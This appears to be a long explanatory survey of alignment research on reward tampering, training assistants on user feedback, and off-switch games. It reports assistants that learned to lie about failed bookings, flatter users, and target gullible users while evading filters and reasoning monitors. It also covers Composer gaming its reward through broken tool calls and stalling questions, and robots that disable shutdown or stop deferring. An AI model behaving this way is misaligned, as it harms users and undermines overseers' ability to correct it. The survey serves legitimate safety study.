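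| Counterfactual reward | To learn what the reward would have been under the default policy | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

Direct learning and counterfactual reward are both forms of uninfluenceable learning. A direct learner, like the robot in an assistance game, treats the true reward as a hidden fact and feedback as evidence about it.

Of these designs, the current-reward agent that ignores later changes comes closest to what Silver and Sutton need. A fitness assistant built this way would neither avoid the user's complaint nor seek praise to change its weights. But it wouldn't prepare for the complaint either. With v = 0, it would prompt the user through the night until the user objected, even if it could easily predict the objection. Such an agent may also undo its own work, for example by filling the goal area with rocks and clearing them out after the correction.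 Its objective ignores future reward functions, so it won't protect them from accidents.

Uninfluenceable learners can plan for several possible rewards and avoid steps they might regret, but the direct and counterfactual kinds have different drawbacks. A direct learner relies on the human model that its designer supplies, and if that model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Boltzmann rationality is a particularly poor model of feedback that the agent has corrupted. A counterfactual learner can learn by observation how people update its reward, but it may ignore a real update that wouldn't have occurred under its default policy. Both may need a lot of computation, and an agent that wants more information could press the user for answers or, in an extreme case, interrogate them by force.

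Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent uses uninfluenceable reward learning but ignores possible changes to the learning process when it plans. It then has no reason to stop a user from replacing that process, for example with one that always returns the current reward function. This keeps the advantages of planning for an uncertain reward and lets the user intervene if the learning goes wrong.

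The guarantees for these designs rest on assumptions that a working teammate can easily break. Most of the guarantees require that feedback affect the world only through the agent's later behaviour, but a push in the kitchen also moves the robot and takes up the teammate's time. A direct learner could therefore have reasons to avoid pushes that are unrelated to learning. It might keep out of the teammate's way to save them trouble or, if it was confident that the short route was right, choose moments when the teammate's hands are full. Direct learning also assumes that feedback gives no information about how the world works. But a teammate may push the robot away from the edge because they have just seen a puddle there, which gives the robot a second reason to seek out pushes.

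None of these designs deals with the recalibrated tracker. In that case, the assistant leaves its reward function alone but falsifies the measurements that go into it. In a similar example from the paper, a self-driving car finds a fault that makes its GPS show it at the destination, so it stops driving. Everitt and colleagues recommend computing the reward from the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. An assistant that has recalibrated the tracker still estimates that the user walks 4,000 steps, so its reward doesn't rise. For this to work, the reward function has to read the estimate correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes show whether it has done the task. Both conditions are hard to guarantee in a large neural network.

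### When the agent changes the person

Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended task stays the same. But a system that works with someone for months may change what that person wants, which makes it less clear which preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant maximises her satisfaction over time, it may do best by soothing her worries about health until she is happy to eat badly. Alice would then be truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

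They model this by letting the person's reward function change with the agent's actions. In their simplest case, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Under his original preferences, each showing is worth −100. Once he believes in conspiracies, each is worth +100. Suppose the system scores every step by what Bob thinks at that moment, as recommender systems roughly do when they count clicks. Showing him conspiracies for H steps then earns

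−100 + 100 × (H − 1),

which is more than zero whenever H is above 2. The system converts Bob even though he didn't want it to. Continual adjustment to a user's satisfaction creates the same incentive, and Bob's feedback can be completely honest throughout.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences removes the reward the system gets for converting him, but if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his reward, it will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Their other example is a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a user with unhealthy patterns of thought and keeps encouraging those patterns, which the user would otherwise have come to question.

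A counterfactual learner might use the preferences Bob would have had without the system. This gives a sensible answer here, but a worse one if the same numbers describe a course of exercise that Bob hates at first and is later glad to have done. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can make the same influence look desirable, even though the mathematics stays the same. The formal model therefore isn't always enough to decide which of a person's preferences should count.

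Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which of a person's preferences to score by, including present and initial preferences. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's wishes count when that person changes. But human helpers don't usually learn, by trial and error over thousands of conversations, which changes in a person lead to better ratings.

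## What has happened when assistants were trained on their users' feedback?

Assistants trained on their users' feedback have become better at earning good feedback, partly by being more helpful and partly in ways their developers did not want. Deployed products have learned to flatter users, add affectionate farewells and dodge tasks they were likely to fail. In experiments with simulated users, assistants also learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage drug use when the user would reward them for it. In all these cases developers chose the reward and retrained the model, whereas the system that Silver and Sutton propose would revise its own reward.

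### Four kinds of simulated conversation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, to maximise the approval of simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs, and rewards support for it | To encourage the user and sometimes explain how to do it |
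| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something risky, and gives higher ratings later if they try it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | The user asks a politically loaded question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

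A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the assistant to make replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, ran new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

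### When only one user in fifty can be manipulated

Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, because most people who talk to a therapist would not reward encouragement to steal. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

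An invented example shows why this earns higher ratings. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| What the assistant does | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting earns the highest reward, but it raises the average by only 0.1, so a developer who watches the average would hardly notice.

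The assistant could learn to target gameable users without being told who they were. In further tests, half of the users were gameable. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the assistant learned to target the people who liked red, and it learned this faster than in the original test. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to work out the user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. With the ratings in the example, encouragement earns a higher rating on average whenever the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 55%, so an assistant that is unsure of the user's type will also harm some users who aren't gameable.

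### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into the training. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The added data also improved the assistant's scores on public tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so a harmful model looked safer. When 2% of users were gameable, even the model trained without safety data scored about the same as the original model. These tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

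The researchers also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter. These often reduced harm, but none solved the problem. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often let this through, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors.

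In the therapy setting, the assistant became harmful even though the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost everything the assistant produced. In an online summary, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the assistant extrapolated from the replies mild enough to pass the filter. Among these, the slightly more harmful ones got better ratings, and the assistant kept moving in that direction. If this is right, a developer can't make such training safe just by deleting every harmful example, because the ratings of the remaining ones still favour harm.

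Reading the assistant's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked it to reason in writing before replying, it usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, but the assistant concluded that they were wrong. The training had never rewarded written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Either way, a monitor that looks for a stated intention to manipulate would miss most of these cases.

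### What simulated users can and cannot show

These experiments show what training does when some users reliably reward harm, but not how many real users would do so, because the researchers wrote the users' tastes into the prompts. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that a booking tool always fails or that trying something harmful leads to better ratings. They argue that manipulation doesn't require many such users. This is convincing as an argument that training creates an incentive to manipulate, but real users rate few replies and rate them inconsistently, so a small group may provide too little data to learn from. The online summary suggests that the number of examples matters more than the group's share of users, which would make large services more vulnerable.

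Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, done at about the same time as theirs, in which training on judgements from real people led models to mislead those judges about whether answers were correct. The stakes were lower than in the therapy setting. Outside judges should also be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually has no information about the judge who will rate it.

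Later work has mostly measured manipulation in finished models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much participants change their beliefs and decisions. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the ranking of models by manipulativeness in one task did not hold in others, and that the highest rates of manipulation occurred only with unusually permissive instructions. Neither paper shows that user feedback caused the manipulation, but the second supports Williams and colleagues' doubts about general-purpose tests.

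### Hearts from real users

Meta has trained a chat model on its users' reactions and tested it on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

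Researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which users had marked with a heart, to predict whether a reply would get one. They then optimised a chat model for this prediction together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They varied the weight on hearts but kept helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in the rate of hearts from real users |
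|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The replies became more cheerful. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight, so the paper's summary is too favorable in saying that helpfulness and safety were maintained. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers tried to filter these cases out of the data, but this helped little, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

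When Han and colleagues gave hearts from users too much weight in the reward, the model began ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". They had noticed that people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly. The model may therefore have learned to produce the farewell that usually accompanies a heart, whether or not the conversation had been useful. They fixed this by rebalancing the rewards.

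This trial did not look for the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Its training data contained about 100,000 hearts. If 2% of users were gameable and gave hearts as often as everyone else, about 2,000 of those hearts would have come from them. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for a model to learn to target them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had recognised a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

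The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI already scored replies with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

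A new reward can have this effect even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary reward and 5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If predicted thumbs have weight b, the totals are 8 + 5b and 6 + 9b. The frank reply has the higher total when b is below 0.5. Above 0.5 the flattering reply does, even though its primary reward is still 2 points lower.

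OpenAI's tests missed the change. The model did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. Such a trial is a weak check on a model trained to earn thumbs ratings, because those ratings are among the measures OpenAI uses in these trials. The model should do well whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering.

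OpenAI recorded what it added, which tests it ran, what the testers reported and when it withdrew the update, but it inferred the cause. It calls its explanation an early assessment, writes that each change "may have played a part", and considers it likely that user feedback amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when evaluated individually. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions training the combined update without the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally.

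OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the measured results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, which it considers often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

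### Models retrained every few hours

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains some of its models several times a day on what programmers do with their output. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version:

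- 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts;
- −0.25 for one that the user rejects;
- 0 for showing nothing.

If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion's average reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and for possible jumps to other parts of the code. Cursor releases a new version and collects the next batch of data every 1.5 to 2 hours because the training method needs data from the current version of the model.

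The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work, and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report no exploit. Acceptance is still an imperfect sign of quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a demonstration, built on an open-source editor, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds, so a programmer who stops to think for longer than that has given negative feedback.

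Cursor now does something similar with Composer, a model that edits whole projects on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it, and releases the new version if it is not significantly worse. In a comparison with real users, the retrained model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

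Composer found two ways to exploit its reward. One involved tool calls, the instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue broken ones on tasks where it was likely to fail. For example, if success earned 1 and failure −1, a real attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn −0.4 on average, while a broken call would earn 0. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

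The other exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The developers wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward function favoured further questions no matter how many it had already asked. The proportion of replies with edits would have fallen sharply if the developers had not noticed the trend and changed the reward function.

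Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users complain and each exploit then works like a bug report. For this to hold, they add, the reward must truly capture what users want. The two exploits they describe left traces that the developers could find and measure, but an edit that looks right and contains a hidden fault might stay in the code without drawing a complaint. At the time of the post, users usually responded within an hour of an edit, and such a fault could take much longer to surface.

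*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender whose developers replaced a learned reward model with signals taken directly from users' behaviour. Watch time rose by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% with the reward model. They argue that the change reduces reward hacking because the signals directly reflect what users prefer. The recommender can no longer exploit a reward model's errors, but it can still exploit the difference between what people watch and what they would want to have watched.

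The learning loop in all these systems still depends partly on people. Composer's parameters change every few hours, but its reward function changes only when an engineer rewrites it, as happened after both exploits. Other work on user feedback is further from a live loop. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed set of real conversations and only recommends continual updating. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should learn continually and objects to relying on people to decide when and how an agent's policy changes, but in Cursor's case people found and closed the loopholes.

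### Users whose wants change

With live training, the assistant also changes sooner after the user does, which matters if the assistant itself is changing what the user wants. The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare and the fault they found in each.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
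| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Can lock them in, or leave the person unhappy |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person develop further, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
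| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Can still reward harmful influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Optimizing for people's final preferences has some appeal, because people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives a system even more freedom to manipulate them than optimizing for their current preferences does. For example, if showing Bob conspiracies just once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, doing so earns −100 by his current preferences but +100 by his final ones. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chat assistants resembles optimizing for final preferences, because people judge a reply after reading it,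 when it may already have persuaded them.

Optimizing for a user's initial preferences can also fail in a less obvious way than lock-in. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He then dislikes the life and values each further step of it at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his initial preferences. Asking users again at intervals doesn't necessarily help. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he is asked again, he will say he wants more conspiracies.

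Another option is to use *reflective* preferences instead, the ones a person would have after careful thought or without their biases. Carroll and colleagues classify such proposals as privileged rewards. They see nothing wrong with this objective if somebody has picked the right preferences, but their formal model doesn't determine which preferences those are. The objective also doesn't guarantee that the person keeps those preferences. Even if Derek's ambition is what he would want on reflection, serving it turns him into someone who no longer shares it.

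OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction amounts to lengthening the period over which the system adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues show that this can help. A recommender that optimises only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that optimises further ahead takes into account that disappointed users will value its later recommendations less. But a longer period also gives the system time to influence users in slower ways and collect the resulting reward. Suppose that soothing Alice's worries about her diet lowers her total satisfaction by 30 points at first and then raises it by 2 points a day. Soothing her then reduces the system's total reward over a week but increases it over a month. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the average reward after the switch can be higher than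 any the system could get without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy brings about the switch.

These results come from small constructed examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the system already knows all the person's possible preferences and how its actions change them, which real systems would have to learn. The problem of choosing an objective would therefore remain even if reward learning worked perfectly.

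The most cautious proposal in the table requires the system to be at least as good as no system at all, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. A tutor can pass if the student would welcome the lessons both before and after taking them. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because he objects beforehand. Helping Derek become a poet fails because he would regret it afterwards, even though it is what he most wants to do now.

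## Does staying uncertain about the reward keep an agent correctable?

Uncertainty about the reward gives an agent a reason to accept correction, but only while it remains unsure about what it has wrong. The assistants that learned to flatter or mislead their users had no way to stop developers from withdrawing them. An agent that plans ahead might look for a way to avoid being shut down, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the agent is running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that disables its off switch to make sure it can fetch the coffee.

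### Why an unsure robot lets a person decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduce the problem to one decision. A robot that aims to get a person what they want is considering an action, but only the person knows what the action is worth. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

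Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20 on average. If the person judges correctly 80% of the time, they allow 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, so waiting for their decision is worth 8p − 4(1 − p) = 12p − 4.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is right 80% of the time | Wait for a person who is always right |
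|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −14 | −1.6 | 2 |
| 60% | −2 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 89% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

A person who is always right stops exactly the bad actions, so waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

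If the person is right 80% of the time, the robot should stop deferring to them once p exceeds 8/9, or 89%. Above that threshold, it expects to lose more from good actions the person stops by mistake than it gains from bad actions they stop correctly. If the person is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to 99.5%. If they are right only half the time, their decision carries no information, and the robot never gains by waiting for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible.

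They also give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's worth is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average increase in the chance that the person allows the action for each extra unit of its worth, and C is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. A robot is therefore more willing to wait if it is less certain or if the person is more sensitive to what is at stake. It is less willing if it expects a large gain or loss and thinks the person may well overrule it. The paper's examples use Boltzmann-rational people, who make most of their mistakes on unimportant choices. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes that assumption.

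In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it wait more often but also made it less useful to the person, and this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

### Confidence in the wrong reward

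A single push makes the kitchen robot 98% sure that its teammate dislikes the edge, which is above the 89% threshold. If the teammate pushed only because they wrongly thought the floor was wet, the robot is wrong. With the same confidence in the off-switch game, it would expect 9.4 from acting and 7.8 from waiting, so it would act without waiting for the person. If the action were bad, acting would lose 20, while waiting would lose only 4 on average.

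*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in a robot's reward model can remove all of its incentive to accept correction. CIRL is another name for an assistance game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and the robot computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

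The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but it prefers the risky action either way because it values that action at either 2 or 54. No order from the human can change its decision, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and the other cases can't make up for it because the human gains at most 2 in each. The theorems about deference don't apply here because they require the robot's beliefs about the reward to be correct given the evidence.

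Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey shutdown instructions. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a path on which the off switch doesn't work, it takes that path. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. If the reward is too large, even a working robot shuts itself down. If it exactly matches the reward the robot expects from carrying on, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch leads the robot to avoid it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program were wrong. The robot must also have no reason to remove it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

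### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the old or new version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

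| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an overall average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even though the user makes no mistakes and the assistant wants exactly what the user wants, under the best plan the assistant runs the code without asking half the time.

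The conflict in this example disappears if the assistant tells the user which code it has. The user can then make every decision correctly, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, at least one optimal plan has it always defer. But they also construct a game in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting, and another in which giving the user more precise information about the operating system makes the assistant ask less often. They leave open whether such cases are common outside constructed examples.

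These games also assume that asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results of the original game depend on this assumption. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −20, a penalty of 3 for asking would lower the tipping point from 89% to 72%.

### Fully updated deference

A robot that learns from people usually becomes more certain over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this undermines uncertainty as a safeguard, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. An unsure robot waits for the person's decision only because that decision is informative. If the robot can get the same information in another way, it can learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

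At p = 0.6, a robot that waits for a person who is right 80% of the time expects 3.2. A robot that disabled its off switch, found out for certain whether the action was good, and acted only if it was would expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility as a limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

Even a robot that at first waits for a person's approval may soon stop waiting. If the person's judgements are independent and each is right 80% of the time, every approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by 4. Starting from 60%, one approval raises the probability to 86% and a second to 96%, so the robot no longer asks before taking this action. A refusal at the start would have lowered the probability to 27%, and the robot would then switch itself off instead of asking again.

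A robot that can foresee all this may resist a shutdown today so that it can act later on what it will have learned. Making it believe that people's behaviour is uninformative doesn't help, because it then has no reason to wait for their decision. If it believes its remaining doubts can never be resolved, it maximises the average of the rewards it still considers possible, much as if that average had been its fixed goal.

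The robot may also be unsure about only a detail of the reward. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would have a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want the paperclips.

If the robot's prior and human model are good enough for its beliefs to settle on the true reward, its refusal to defer does little harm, because it does what the person wants anyway. Refusal is dangerous when the robot's beliefs settle on a wrong reward. The person then tries to switch the robot off, but its beliefs already account for such behaviour, so the attempt gives it no reason to revise them. Carey's robot starts with this kind of false belief about the reward, while a robot with a misspecified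 human model can acquire one by learning.

Uncertainty can still be useful as a temporary safeguard. While a robot is learning, it has reason to wait, and its developers can use that time to look for errors. This works best if the robot can't disable its off switch or doesn't plan far enough ahead to see a reason to. If it can do both, the objection is a strong reason not to rely on uncertainty alone.

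### Obeying orders or inferring what they mean

A robot that follows every order avoids these problems but creates others. In an example from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for when robots should refuse instructions, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. An obedient robot lifts the crate and may drop it, while a better one explains that it can't do this safely and offers to fetch a dolly. The benchmark includes a robot that executes every command, to measure the harm this causes.

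In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a human who gives an order in each round and a robot that either follows it or does what its current estimate of the reward recommends. They prove that if the robot's models are right, acting on the average of the candidate rewards is never worse in expectation than obeying, and is better unless the human is perfectly rational. For example, if five independent orders about the same choice are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, so a robot that combines them makes fewer mistakes than one that follows only the latest order.

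The advantage can disappear if the robot's candidate rewards leave out something the human cares about. Suppose the kitchen robot considers only rewards that count steps. The long route is worse under all of them, so the robot treats every order to take it as a slip. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but eventually did as well as possible. A designer who isn't sure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

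How the robot estimates the reward also matters. A robot that keeps only the reward that best fits the orders is at least as likely to follow the first order as any other robot that infers a reward. In Milli and colleagues' model, its actions also stay the same if it misjudges how reliable the human is, because this changes only the scale of the estimated reward. A robot that averages over all candidate rewards would do better with perfect models, but misjudging the human's reliability can change its actions. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

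### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Several methods try to make a robot unsure about the points on which it is likely to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, begin with a reward that a designer has written by hand. The designer had certain situations in mind when writing it, so the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations. It assumes that

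P(stated reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × the true return of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training).

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward. Rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training remain about equally likely, even though the designer wrote down only one of them.

The researchers tested this in a grid called Lavaland. The designer trained a robot on a map of dirt and grass and did not consider lava, which covered 5% of the test map. A robot that took the stated reward literally could walk through the lava because the designer had set no penalty for it. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so a robot using inverse reward design stayed uncertain about lava, and a cautious planner kept it away.

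The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting ones on new terrain. The robot headed for a target that both detected. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only raw measurements of each square, and it still avoided the lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the stated reward depended on those labels. Inference was harder in that case because the robot had to find rewards on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and also estimate how uncertain those rewards were.

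Inverse reward design catches errors in how the stated reward treats things that were absent from training or never varied independently there. It can catch these errors before the agent exploits them, whereas reward repair finds errors by observing what the agent does with its reward. But inverse reward design misses errors in how the stated reward treats the training situations themselves, because it assumes that the designer got those roughly right. The candidate rewards must also include a good approximation of the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their error model doesn't cover designers with systematic biases.

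### Acting cautiously and asking

A robot that maximises the average of several possible rewards behaves as though that average were certain, so knowing that several rewards are possible doesn't make it careful. Suppose a 3-step shortcut opens in the kitchen, and the robot estimates a 5% chance that using it carries a hidden penalty of 55. The usual route has a return of −8.

| Plan | If the shortcut is harmless | If it is harmful | Average |
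|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | −3 | −58 | −5.75 |
| Take the usual route | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Ask, then choose | −3 | −8 | −3.25 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut, while one that maximises the worst case keeps to the usual route and earns 5 less on every trip if the shortcut is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the same drawback in Lavaland, where a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

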